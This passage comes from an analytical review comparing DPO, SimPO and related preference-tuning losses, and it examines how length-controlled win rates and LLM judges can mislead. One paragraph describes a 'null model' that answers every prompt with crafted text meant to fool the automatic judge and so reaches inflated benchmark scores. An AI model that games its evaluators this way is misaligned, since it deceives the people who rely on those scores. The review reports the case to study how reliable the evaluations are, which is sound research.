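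For Gemma, the correction changes little. The SimPO version has a raw win rate of 65.9% and an LC win rate of 72.4%, compared with 46.1% and 55.0% for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The two models' answers are almost equally long, at 1,833 and 1,802 characters, so verbosity can't account for the 17-point lead that remains after correction. The lead still doesn't show that Gemma, with 9 billion parameters, is the better model. It is first on this list by either measure, but human voters on Chatbot Arena ranked it 25th in September 2024, so the judge must have been rewarding something besides length that people valued less.

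## Does SimPO's lead over DPO hold in independent reruns?

Later teams nearly always find SimPO ahead of DPO when they control for length, and often find the two level when they don't. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* reports scores from June 2026 in which the leader changes with length control. On Llama-3-Instruct, DPO leads by raw win rate, 39.5% to 37.7%, while SimPO leads by length-controlled (LC) win rate, 44.0% to 41.8%. On Gemma-2-9B, DPO leads by raw win rate, 70.4% to 66.1%, while SimPO leads by LC win rate, 73.1% to 66.9%. These results bear only on claim (b), whether one tuning method beats another.

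Length correction creates SimPO's lead here, as it did with the ArmoRM labels in Meng and colleagues' own results, although critics of the leaderboards expected it to remove leads. On Llama-3-Instruct, answers averaged 1,763 characters for SimPO, 1,909 for DPO and 2,049 for the baseline. SimPO's answers were shorter than the baseline's by about twice as much as DPO's were, and its score rose 6.4 points with the correction, compared with 2.4 for DPO. DPO's raw lead and SimPO's corrected lead are both small. Judging by the standard errors that Meng and colleagues gave for this model, the difference between two such scores has an error of about 2 points, roughly the size of either lead.

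### Where the rerun scores come from

The June 2026 paper uses the same starting models as Meng and colleagues, and its training data is the preference data they released. It doesn't state whether its DPO and SimPO scores come from new training runs or from models others had already trained, so we can't tell how independent the comparison is.

The 2026 paper's Gemma scores for DPO probably come from yet another source, *AlphaDPO* (2024), which introduces a variant of SimPO, but with the LC and raw columns swapped. *AlphaDPO* lists DPO on Gemma with an LC win rate of 70.4% and a raw win rate of 66.9%, and the 2026 paper has the same two numbers in the opposite order. Every other Gemma result in the 2026 paper has an LC win rate at least two points above the raw one, even where the answers are longer than DPO's. If the columns are swapped back, DPO's raw lead on Gemma shrinks from 4.3 points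 to 0.8, and SimPO's LC lead shrinks from 6.2 points to 2.7, though the winner still depends on the metric.

Two other papers compare DPO and SimPO on Meng and colleagues' data while promoting a third method. *AlphaDPO* reports tuning every baseline thoroughly, and Jang and colleagues label their results "best-tuned". The table shows SimPO's lead over DPO in points, with negative numbers where DPO was ahead.

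| Source | Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, LC | Arena-Hard, uncorrected | Arena-Hard, style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AlphaDPO* | Llama-3-Instruct | −0.1 | +3.6 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| | Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | −1.2 | +3.7 | −0.3 | +2.4 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | −1.9 | +2.0 | −1.0 | +1.1 |
| | Mistral-Instruct | +14.2 | +9.9 | +6.7 | +6.7 |
| Jang and colleagues | Llama-3-Instruct | +1.2 | +4.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
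| | Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | −0.3 | +4.1 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| | Mistral-Base | +8.0 | +6.7 | +6.7 | +7.4 |
| | Mistral-Instruct | +11.1 | +7.4 | +1.7 | +1.7 |

SimPO leads on length-controlled (LC) win rate in all eight rows, but on Llama-3-Instruct and Gemma the raw scores are within two points of each other and more often favour DPO. SimPO also leads everywhere on Arena-Hard with style control, but by at most 2.4 points on these stronger models. The Mistral models are the only ones where SimPO clearly wins on AlpacaEval 2 both with and without length control.

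SimPO's large leads on Mistral depend a good deal on how well each team got DPO to work. On Mistral-Instruct, SimPO's LC win rate was 32.1% in Meng and colleagues' own results, 32.8% in Jang and colleagues' and 30.2% in *AlphaDPO*. DPO's varied more, at 26.8%, 25.4% and 20.3% respectively. In *AlphaDPO*, where SimPO's lead is largest, DPO improved the starting model by only 1.3 points, compared with 9.7 in Meng and colleagues' runs. *AlphaPO* (2025), which presents another SimPO variant, reports improvements in LC win rate over each baseline which imply that SimPO's score was about 5 to 7% higher than DPO's on Llama 3 but nearly 40% higher on Mistral. DPO evidently takes more care to tune on Mistral-Instruct.

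### The released models before another judge

Meng and colleagues published their models, so other teams can score them again without training anything. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* rescored them in May 2026 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Any change from the original results must come from how the team generated and judged the answers.

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, LC | Arena-Hard | Tokens on Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
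|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base, after SFT | DPO | 17.7 | 22.9 | 38.5 | 921 | 6.54 |
| | SimPO | 29.1 | 32.3 | 47.0 | 796 | 6.13 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | DPO | 44.7 | 49.0 | 54.0 | 533 | 6.73 |
| | SimPO | 47.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 505 | 6.51 |

When both methods start from the SFT model, SimPO leads DPO on Arena-Hard by 8.5 points with answers that are 14% shorter. This is better evidence for SimPO than any length-controlled (LC) score, because the judge preferred the shorter answers without any length correction. In Meng and colleagues' Arena-Hard results for the same models, SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's. So answer length depends on generation settings as well as training, and the original suspicion that SimPO won this comparison by writing more is now much weaker.

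SimPO leads DPO by one point on Arena-Hard when training starts from the instruct model. The team repeated the evaluation three times and got averages of 55.9 for SimPO and 55.3 for DPO, with confidence intervals that overlap almost entirely. The intervals were far apart when training started from the SFT model. These intervals cover only the randomness in answering and judging, since every repeat used the same trained models and prompts.

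MT-Bench favours DPO in both cases. When training starts from the SFT model, DPO leads by 0.4, which is a large gap for this benchmark. When it starts from the instruct model, SimPO also scores below the instruct model itself, which had 6.78. The April 2024 comparison of benchmarks showed that MT-Bench separates similar models poorly, so these scores don't overturn the Arena-Hard result. But SimPO's advantage on this model doesn't hold even across LLM-judged tests.

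### Eight losses under one protocol

All of these comparisons reuse Meng and colleagues' preference data, and some reuse their models. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) trained new models to compare eight losses. They started from the same fine-tuned model each time and tuned the settings for each loss.

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the models in two stages. They first fine-tuned a base model on about 208,000 example dialogues from UltraChat, then trained it on the preference pairs of UltraFeedback. Two of the eight losses, ORPO and ASFT, originally combined supervised and preference training in a single stage and had no $\beta$ to set the strength of the preference signal. The team moved the supervised part into the first stage and added a $\beta$. In a preliminary test, the separate first stage alone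 raised ORPO's LC win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%, so ORPO had looked much weaker than DPO because of its training schedule.

They tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each loss, usually with three or four learning rates, on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives results for the two Llama models. The top-three averages show how much a method's best score depends on one lucky setting.

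| Method | Type | LC win rate, 3B | LC win rate, 8B | Average of top three settings, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.43 | 26.82 | 26.16 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.24 | 28.18 | 27.07 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.56 | 27.65 | 26.99 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.67 | 28.25 | 25.67 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.36 | 23.15 | 22.52 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.33 | 23.21 | 22.51 | 15.1 |
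| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.62 | 23.19 | 22.75 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.63 | 20.82 | 20.26 | 13.5 |

SimPO leads DPO by 0.8 points of length-controlled (LC) win rate at 8B and trails it by 0.9 at 3B. On Arena-Hard at 8B, it leads by 2.5 points, but the confidence intervals overlap. By comparison, DPO raised the 8B model's LC win rate by more than 16 points.

The closest match to the new study in Meng and colleagues' work is Llama-3-Base, where SimPO scored 22.0% and DPO 18.2%, a lead of 3.8 points. Both methods scored higher in the new study, but DPO rose by 8.6 points and SimPO by 5.7. The newer base model may account for some of the rise, and a wider hyperparameter search probably helped DPO. DPO's best $\beta$ was 0.003 on Llama 8B and 0.005 on Mistral, so testing only values of 0.01 and above would have understated its performance.

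At 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO less extensively. They tried only one learning rate and kept the ratio of the margin $\gamma$ to $\beta$ fixed, because Meng and colleagues had already tuned SimPO for the same data and model size. SimPO is sensitive to the learning rate, so a fuller search might have widened its narrow lead. On the 3B model, they tried four learning rates, and SimPO still trailed DPO. On Mistral, they ran a full search that included the margin. SimPO had the best Arena-Hard score of all eight methods there, 22.3, but IPO had the best LC win rate.

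In this study, dividing a response's log-probability by its length, as SimPO and ORPO do, brought no consistent benefit over using the sum, as DPO and IPO do. At 8B, the two pairs have almost the same average LC win rate, and at 3B, DPO and IPO are slightly ahead on average.

#### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The clearest difference is between pairwise and pointwise losses, and DPO and SimPO are both pairwise. A pairwise loss depends only on how far the preferred answer's score exceeds the rejected one's, while a pointwise loss pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected one's down separately.

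Suppose the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected answer scores 1. With $\beta = 1$, a DPO-style loss is $-\ln\sigma(2-1)$, or 0.31, and ASFT's loss is $-\ln\sigma(2)-\ln\sigma(-1)$, or 1.44. If both scores fall by 1.5, to 0.5 and −0.5, the gap between them doesn't change, so the DPO-style loss stays at 0.31, but ASFT's loss drops to 0.95. A pointwise loss therefore rewards the model for shifting the scores of all answers to a prompt together. Gorbatovski and colleagues think this takes up capacity that the model could have used to tell hard pairs apart.

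At 8B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one, and the average gap was 5.1 points of LC win rate. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and the actual division gave the largest gap on each of the four measures the team used. A permutation test therefore gives $p = 1/70$, or 0.014, the lowest value it can produce here. On Mistral, every pairwise method also beat every pointwise one. At 3B, the gap in LC win rate was only half a point ($p = 0.057$).

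The team's explanation is that a small model lacks the capacity to do much shifting and a large enough model can do both tasks, so the difference appears at sizes in between. They tested this with tiny networks on artificial data. When the data contained a bias shared by all answers to a prompt, the gap between the two kinds of loss was clearest in networks with about three hidden units and disappeared above four. This supports the explanation, though the networks were far smaller than an 8-billion-parameter model.

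#### "Similarly or worse than DPO"

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, all methods perform "similarly or worse than DPO". Yet they also describe ORPO as the best overall at 8B, and all three of DPO's pairwise rivals score higher than DPO in that table. These statements are consistent only if "similarly" covers leads of one or two points, which is a reasonable reading. ORPO leads DPO by 1.4 points in LC win rate, but the scores have standard errors of roughly 0.8 each, and ORPO's top-three average is below DPO's. The summary slightly understates SimPO's performance, because SimPO's top-three average is also 0.8 points above DPO's. Its lead therefore doesn't rest on a single setting, though it is too small to be sure of.

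The study also includes tests that need no judge. The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on preference pairs for maths and averaged their accuracy over six sets of problems. DPO beat SimPO by 30.2% to 28.9% at 7B and by 32.8% to 31.5% at 14B. The team searched more widely for SimPO's settings than for DPO's, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain SimPO's lower accuracy. At 14B, however, about two thirds of the difference comes from Minerva, a set of university-level science problems.

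*AlphaPO* introduced a newer loss and reported LC win rates 7 to 10% higher than SimPO's in relative terms. That advantage didn't carry over when Gorbatovski and colleagues trained with the AlphaPO reward on the maths pairs. Accuracy was 29.5% and 31.6%, close to SimPO's and below DPO's. This doesn't refute the original result, because maths accuracy and LC win rate measure different things.

### The cost of tuning less well

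The best run from a large search is of limited use to someone who can do only a few runs. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared whole distributions of runs. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on one dataset about safety and helpfulness, tested it on prompts from another, and scored the answers with a reward model.

With the best settings for each method, SimPO and DPO nearly tied. SimPO's answer won 51.1% of the direct comparisons and DPO's won 47.5%, with the rest tied. SimPO's answers were 23% shorter, averaging about 92 tokens compared with about 120 for DPO. This near tie in raw win rate, with shorter answers from SimPO, resembles the results on Llama-3-Instruct, even though the model, data and kind of judge were different.

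Ahrabian and colleagues then compared the runs at the 75th percentile, which beat three quarters of the runs with the same method. DPO's share of wins against SimPO fell to 44.3%. Many DPO runs had barely improved on the starting model. They conclude that SimPO gives a better chance of a good result from a limited search.

That conclusion depends on which settings were searched. The largest $\beta$ was 50 times the smallest for DPO but only 2.5 times the smallest for SimPO, whose margins ranged from 0.5 to 1.6. A DPO run with $\beta = 0.5$ keeps the model close to its starting point, so some of the disappointing runs were predictable, and a narrower range would have made DPO look more reliable. SimPO is sometimes sensitive to its settings too. On Llama-3-Instruct, its results swung with the learning rate.

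### How different are the two methods?

The near-ties are less surprising when one writes the losses side by side. Ahrabian and colleagues also tested DPO with length normalisation, which they call LN-DPO. Let $a_\theta(y)$ be the average log-probability per token under the model in training and $a_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the same average under the reference model. The expression inside $\sigma$ is then

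$$\beta\big[a_\theta(y_w) - a_\theta(y_l)\big] - \beta\big[a_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - a_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big].$$

SimPO has the same first term but replaces the second with a constant, $\gamma$, so the two losses differ only in how they set the margin. Suppose $\beta = 2$ and the reference model gives the preferred answer an average log-probability of −0.9 per token and the rejected one −1.1. LN-DPO's margin is then 0.4. If the reference model ranks the pair the other way round, the margin falls to −0.4. SimPO with $\gamma = 1$ uses a margin of 1 in both cases. In Ahrabian and colleagues' tests, LN-DPO's best run scored between DPO's and SimPO's on most measures, with answers 16% shorter than DPO's.

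Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. They sorted more than ten DPO variants by seven components and tested which components helped. When they added a fixed margin to ordinary DPO, its score fell steadily as the margin grew, which is odd if the margin is what makes SimPO work. They argue that SimPO's margin replaces a reference model, because using it is equivalent to comparing the trained model with a hypothetical one that ranks every pair correctly and by the same amount.

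Their own loss, RainbowPO, mixes this imaginary reference with the real one. It also divides by length and lets the strength of the preference signal vary with the prompt. Training with RainbowPO raised Llama-3-Instruct's LC win rate from 22.9% to 51.7%, and Zhao and colleagues found that removing any component lowered the result. This is the best argument against the view that all the variants are interchangeable, because it suggests that several small improvements can add up.

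The 29-point gain is measured from the starting model, so it is little evidence for or against claim (b). With ArmoRM labels, Meng and colleagues had reached 48.2% from the same model with plain DPO and 53.7% with SimPO. Zhao and colleagues also found IPO weaker than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues found it slightly stronger at 8B. Rankings among these closely related losses seem to change easily between teams' setups.

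SimPO's lead over DPO has held up better in later comparisons than *AlphaDPO*'s lead over SimPO, at least among teams that train on Meng and colleagues' data. *AlphaDPO*'s loss keeps SimPO's fixed margin and adjusts it for each pair according to how far the model has moved from the reference. In its own paper, it beat SimPO on LC win rate in all four settings, by 1.0 to 3.1 points. In the later tables from Jang and colleagues and from *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, it beat SimPO in only two of six comparisons, while SimPO beat DPO on LC win rate in all six.

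## Can a length-corrected score still mislead?

A length-corrected score can be too low if the correction penalizes useful content that made an answer longer, or too high if it leaves in advantages unrelated to quality. The length-controlled (LC) win rate therefore understates how much DPO and SimPO improved their models if the first error is larger, and overstates it if the second is.

### Useful content also adds length

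Dubois and colleagues count length among the "undesirable mediators" of a verdict, where a mediator is a step on the causal path from the model to the judge's choice. Calling length undesirable assumes that it carries only bias. But a better model may write longer answers because it has more useful information to give, and the judge may prefer those answers for that information. The regression measures length but not content, so when it sets the difference in length to zero, it removes the credit for useful content along with the credit for padding.

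Imagine a benchmark in which half the prompts ask how to bleed a radiator and the other half ask for the capital of Australia. The tested model explains every step of bleeding the radiator, including one that the baseline forgets, so its answer is one standard deviation longer. A judge with no interest in length prefers that answer 75% of the time. To the other question both models reply "Canberra", and the judge has no preference. The raw win rate is 62.5%. The regression, however, finds that the tested model does better only where it writes more, so it attributes the whole advantage to length. The corrected score is 50%, and a real improvement has disappeared. (The example leaves out the instruction term and the penalties on the fit, which would soften the result.)

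A second model might add only pleasantries to the radiator answer, and a judge who likes long answers might also prefer it 75% of the time. The corrected score is again 50%, but this time it is right. The regression produces the same score in both cases because its inputs are identical.

To tell the two models apart, we would need different data, such as pairs of answers that differ in length but not in content. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generate such pairs to train reward models. *RATE* (2024) instead uses a language model to rewrite answers so that one attribute changes, then to rewrite the results again so that side effects of the rewriting cancel out. Its estimates suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons between long and short answers.

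Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the LC win rate assumes, as a simplification, that one wants to compare the two models as if their answers were equally long. But someone asking about a cold radiator wants to know which of the two actual answers helps more.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the quality that a judge perceives into desirability and information mass. Desirability, which doesn't depend on length, covers whether an answer is correct, consistent and free of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy, and it tends to grow with length.

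They tested the idea by giving GPT-4 Turbo various instructions and comparing the results with its usual answers. The usual answer pasted three times was longer but added no information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Answers written to be detailed won 65.8% of the time, and those written to be concise won 16.0%. So the judge does not reward length as such, which fits its earlier resistance to padded lists. The entropy measure is crude, though, since it can't distinguish a fact the user needs from one the user doesn't.

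Hu and colleagues then built AdapAlpaca, a version of the benchmark that matches answer lengths before judging instead of correcting for length afterwards. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five reference answers to each prompt, one in each 200-word range from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The benchmark compares each tested answer with the reference in the same range. Twenty-five people who work with language models in the tech industry also judged the answers. The table gives win rates in percent.

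| Model | Instruction | Judge, raw | Judge, LC | People, usual baseline | People, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Concise | 16.0 | 35.2 | 10.8 | 29.6 |
| | Detailed | 65.8 | 54.1 | 61.6 | 56.0 |
| | Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2 | 49.4 | 66.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | Concise | 11.1 | 25.7 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| | Detailed | 50.8 | 38.6 | 46.1 | 42.0 |
| | Detailed, relevant and logical | 56.5 | 42.6 | 53.5 | 51.6 |
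| Qwen1.5-72B | Concise | 13.2 | 31.0 | 9.2 | 8.6 |
| | Detailed | 42.7 | 38.5 | 45.5 | 40.0 |
| | Detailed, relevant and logical | 48.9 | 40.6 | 46.6 | 43.2 |

Against the usual baseline, the raw win rate is within 6 points of people's choices in every row, while the LC win rate is off by 6 to 24 points. The LC win rate isn't meant to predict how people vote on answers of unequal length, and people may also favour length for its own sake, so these gaps don't by themselves justify Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the LC metric has inherent problems.

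The column for matched lengths is a fairer test, and the LC win rate is closer to it than the raw win rate is in six of the nine rows. The LC win rate is furthest off for the concise answers from Llama and Qwen, at 26% and 31%, when people preferred them to similarly short references only 7% and 9% of the time. (Strictly, the LC win rate estimates the result if the tested answers were longer, not if the references were shorter, but the regression uses only the difference in length, so the two are equivalent.) For GPT-4 Turbo's "detailed, relevant and logical" answers, the LC win rate was too low. At 49.4%, it implies no improvement over the usual answers, yet people preferred the new ones 58.9% of the time at similar length.

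The same benchmark directly tests claim (a), that tuning improves a model over its starting point. Hu and colleagues ran Tülu 2, an open model family, before and after DPO, which lengthened the answers by about 80 words. Matching lengths reduced DPO's gain from 4.7 points to 3.2 for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 6.5 to 5.1 at 13 billion and from 8.3 to 7.0 at 70 billion, so between 68 and 84% of the raw gain survived. In Lu and colleagues' own DPO run, the 13-billion-parameter model gained 5.0 points of LC win rate, close to the 5.1 points found here with a quite different correction.

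The matching is rough because each range is 200 words wide. An answer that grows from 190 to 210 words is compared with references averaging 355 words instead of 146, which counts against the longer answer. If anything, this would understate DPO's gain.

### Reward models that overcorrect

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained several reward models on WebGPT, a dataset of human choices between answers to open-ended questions. An ordinary reward model agreed with the human choice 62.2% of the time. Agreement was lower for two models designed to remove the influence of length: 59.1% for one trained on pairs balanced for length, and 57.9% for Odin, a method that learns a separate length score and discards it.

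Bu and colleagues argue that the right length depends on the question. A request beginning "Explain to me like I'm five" calls for a fuller answer than a question about what makes garlic spicy. The two corrected models were wrong more often than the ordinary model on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer (about 45% of the time, compared with 19%), but less often on the other pairs (37% and 39%, compared with 64%).

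These error rates are weaker evidence than they seem. Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by whether people had chosen the longer or the shorter answer, not by what the question needed, so any model that stops favouring longer answers must get worse on the first group and better on the second. The lower overall agreement is more informative, but if the annotators themselves favoured length for its own sake, some of the lost agreement was agreement with that bias. When Bu and colleagues used the reward models to train language models, the results depended on the method. GPT-4o preferred the model trained with Odin in 28% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 31%, although the Odin-trained model's answers were a fifth shorter. The model trained with the length-balanced reward model did much worse, winning 25% of comparisons and losing 45%, and its answers were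 less than half as long as those of the model trained with the ordinary reward model.

Bu and colleagues' own method predicts from each prompt how much length should count. It agreed with the human choices 63.2% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary reward model, and its scores barely correlated with length. On two other base models, it did slightly worse than the ordinary one but better than both corrected ones.

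School mathematics avoids biased labels because each question has one right answer, whatever annotators prefer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models choose between a wrong answer and a right one. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, and the right ones were either concise (171 words on average) or verbose (477 words). Four recent models picked the right answer 75 to 85% of the time when it was concise, but only 56 to 71% of the time when it was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and had evidently overcorrected. An older model had the opposite bias, picking the right answer 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% when it was verbose.

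A language model wrote the verbose answers by expanding the concise ones, and it may have introduced some mistakes. But when Fein and colleagues removed the direction in each model's internal activations that separates verbose from concise answers, the model with the largest drop recovered from 56% to 76% on verbose answers, with no loss on concise ones. Most of that drop must therefore have come from the length or style of the text.

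A fixed penalty can also harm the model trained on the reward. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 76.0% on school mathematics after reinforcement learning with a penalty of 0.001 per token, compared with 83.9% for the baseline. Its average over nine tests fell by 1.5 points, but a second starting model gained 0.9 points on average with the same penalty.

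Other work found that removing length bias helps. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* describes a method that estimates how much of a reward comes from length and subtracts it. This raised the scores of 33 reward models on a standard test by an average of 3.11 points and brought their rankings closer to human preferences. Overcorrection therefore depends on how much is removed and by what method, and we can't tell from these results how large the error in the LC win rate is.

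### What the correction leaves in

The LC regression can also remove too little of the effect of length. It estimates that effect by comparing a model's longer answers with its shorter ones. If every answer exceeded the baseline's by the same 500 characters of padding, the fit couldn't separate length from quality, and the extra penalty on the length coefficient would make it attribute most of the advantage to quality. Real length differences are never this uniform, but a model whose answers are far longer than the baseline's on nearly every prompt poses almost the same problem, because the hyperbolic tangent levels off and the length term barely varies.

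*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits, then ran AlpacaEval 2 with looser and tighter limits in the prompts. The trained model's LC win rate ranged from about 23% to 29% depending on the limit. It scored 26.5% with no limit, and the original Llama model scored 22.9%, so the choice of limit could erase nearly all of the apparent gain from training or increase it by more than half. Some of this variation is probably a real change in quality, because a tight limit can remove useful content.

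The researchers argue that many prompts have no correct length for the answer. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences on a phone or several pages in a report. They therefore propose putting a word limit in the prompt. In their version of AlpacaEval, the limit for each prompt is the length of the shortest of three strong models' answers, and an answer that exceeds it loses automatically.

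This version gives a useful check on the LC win rate, because the researchers also scored two models before and after further training that ended with ordinary DPO:

| Model | Average length in words | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Win rate with word limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 303 | 22.6 | 22.9 | 22.5 |
| With DPO | 308 | 25.8 | 26.3 | 25.1 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 296 | 14.7 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
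| With DPO | 218 | 12.6 | 23.3 | 10.4 |

For the Llama-3 model, all three measures show a gain of about 3 points. For the Llama-2 model, the LC win rate rose by 9.4 points while the other two measures fell slightly. The tuned model even broke the word limits less often (15% of the time, down from 28%), which should have helped it. Training had made the answers a quarter shorter, and the correction apparently credited the model with wins it would have had with longer answers, an estimate the other two measures don't support.

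Formatting and tone can also raise a score at any length, and the LC regression has no term for either, though Dubois and colleagues note that such terms could be added. Reward models can easily acquire these preferences. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* reports an experiment in which about 2% of the training pairs wrongly favored bold text or lists. The resulting model preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and answers with lists 92.5% of the time, where 50% would have been neutral. Fein and colleagues found that opening a correct answer with an admission of uncertainty made reward models 22.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to prefer it to a wrong one. Since reward models label much of the training data for DPO and SimPO, a tuned model could learn to write in a confident, heavily formatted style, and a judge with similar biases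 would then reward that style.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most extreme failure. Its "null model" answers every prompt with the same irrelevant text, crafted to mislead the judge. It achieved an LC win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, when the best verified entry on the leaderboard had 57.5%. Its raw win rate was 76.9%, so the length correction, which favours short outputs, made the score even less accurate. The null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Because a high score from an LLM judge doesn't guarantee that the judge assessed the answers, someone still has to read them.

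### How much could these errors change the gains?

Supporters of the LC win rate can reply that ordinary tuning does nothing like this. The null model needed text written specifically to confuse the judge. When Zheng, Pang and colleagues tried constant answers that merely praised themselves, the judge gave them win rates below 1%. Neither DPO nor SimPO searches for text that confuses the judge, and such text isn't needed to explain an LC win rate of 40% or 50% from a model that answers the questions. A much milder problem is that developers who choose among training runs by their AlpacaEval scores can still favour whatever the judge overrates.

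Supporters also argue that the LC win rate agrees with Chatbot Arena's rankings better than the raw win rate does. Hu and colleagues criticize the LC win rate, but their data also support it. As GPT-4 Turbo's reference answers grew from an average of 146 words to 708, their raw win rate against its usual answers rose from 20.7% to 71.2%, while their LC win rate stayed between 43.8% and 54.3%. The LC win rate fell to 36.2% only for the longest references, which averaged about 913 words. The raw win rate also dropped for these answers, so they were probably worse. The correction removes most of the effect of length, though an error of several points can remain for any one model.

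An error of that size doesn't threaten most of the gains over the starting models. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, DPO and SimPO raised the LC win rate by 6.7 to 27.7 points. Only the smallest gain, DPO's on Mistral-Base, is close to the 6-point range that word limits alone produced. The raw win rate also rose in every case, whereas the Llama-2 model's improvement appeared only after correction. Where tuning lengthened the answers, overcorrection would mean that the true gain is larger than the LC figure. DPO's true gain on Gemma, for example, could be anywhere from the corrected 16.7 points to the raw 27.3, depending on how much of the added text was useful. On Llama-3-Instruct, the raw scores rose while the answers got shorter, so claim (a) doesn't depend on length correction there. A preference for formatting or tone could still account for part of any of these gains.

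SimPO's lead over DPO is much more vulnerable to errors in the length correction. The lead was 3.8 to 6.4 points of LC win rate, and a single model's score varied by roughly that much under different word limits. On Gemma, and on Llama-3-Instruct with ArmoRM labels, nearly all of the lead came from the credit the correction gave SimPO for shorter answers. The Llama-2 result shows that this credit can be badly wrong. A comparison against references of matched length would be a better test, but Hu and colleagues ran it only for DPO. The lead on Llama-3-Base is more secure, because in the 2026 rescoring on Arena-Hard the judge preferred SimPO's answers even though they were shorter.

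Claim (c), that open models match proprietary ones, depends most on the credit given for brevity. The correction nearly doubled the score of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, bringing it level with Snorkel's entry. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the correction scored concise answers 6 to 22 points too high. GPT-4 wasn't told to be brief, so its error may well be smaller, but if its score were even 6 points too high, Snorkel's entry would be ahead. It is safer to conclude that Snorkel's model fell short of Claude 3 Opus, because Claude led it by 40 points on Arena-Hard with answers of similar length and no correction.

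## Do the gains appear with human voters and on tests with checkable answers?

Human voters prefer Meng and colleagues' best SimPO model to the model it started from, but by a much smaller margin than LLM judges do. On tests with checkable answers, tuning leaves general knowledge almost unchanged. DPO and SimPO made Llama 3, but not Gemma 2, much worse at school mathematics, and the LLM judges' ratings didn't reflect that decline.

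### The votes on Gemma 2

Meng and colleagues relied on automatic scores while they developed SimPO. To check whether people agreed, they submitted their best model, the SimPO version of Gemma-2-9B, to Chatbot Arena. On 16 September 2024 it ranked 25th, ahead of every other model with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while Google's original ranked 36th. This supports claim (a), that tuning improves a model over its starting point, but it doesn't test claim (b), that one tuning method beats another, because the comparison has no DPO version.

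Scores, unlike ranks, show how large the improvement was. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automatic copy of the Arena's table from 12 June 2025, gives each entry's developer, licence and number of votes but not the model's name. The only entry from Princeton, where two of SimPO's three authors worked, is evidently the SimPO model. Two Google entries are probably the original Gemma-2-9B and the larger Gemma-2-27B.

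| Entry | Votes | Score | 95% interval | Rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton, evidently Gemma-2-9B with SimPO | 10,548 | 1230 | 1225–1236 | 85 | 82 |
| Google, probably Gemma-2-9B | 57,197 | 1206 | 1204–1209 | 103 | 98 |
| Google, probably Gemma-2-27B | 79,538 | 1233 | 1231–1235 | 85 | 80 |

The SimPO model leads the probable original by 24 points, and the intervals don't overlap. On the Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so with a 24-point lead, voters would prefer the SimPO model about 53% of the time. That is enough to put the tuned model level with a Google model three times its size. A second copy from Cherry AI, dated 25 June, shows a lead of 25 points.

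The difference between the two models was much bigger with LLM judges. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, their raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 imply that the judge would pick the SimPO version about 76% of the time in a direct comparison. The length-controlled (LC) win rates imply 72%, and the Arena-Hard scores imply 68%. Voters' 53% should be somewhat lower than these figures, because people disagree with one another, can vote for a tie and ask different questions. But length bias can't explain much of the discrepancy, since correcting for length only lowers the figure from 76% to 72%. The judges apparently favored something else that mattered less to voters.

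DPO's gain was similarly small in Lu and colleagues' human evaluation, where the share of answers that annotators accepted rose by two percentage points after training.

### What style control removes

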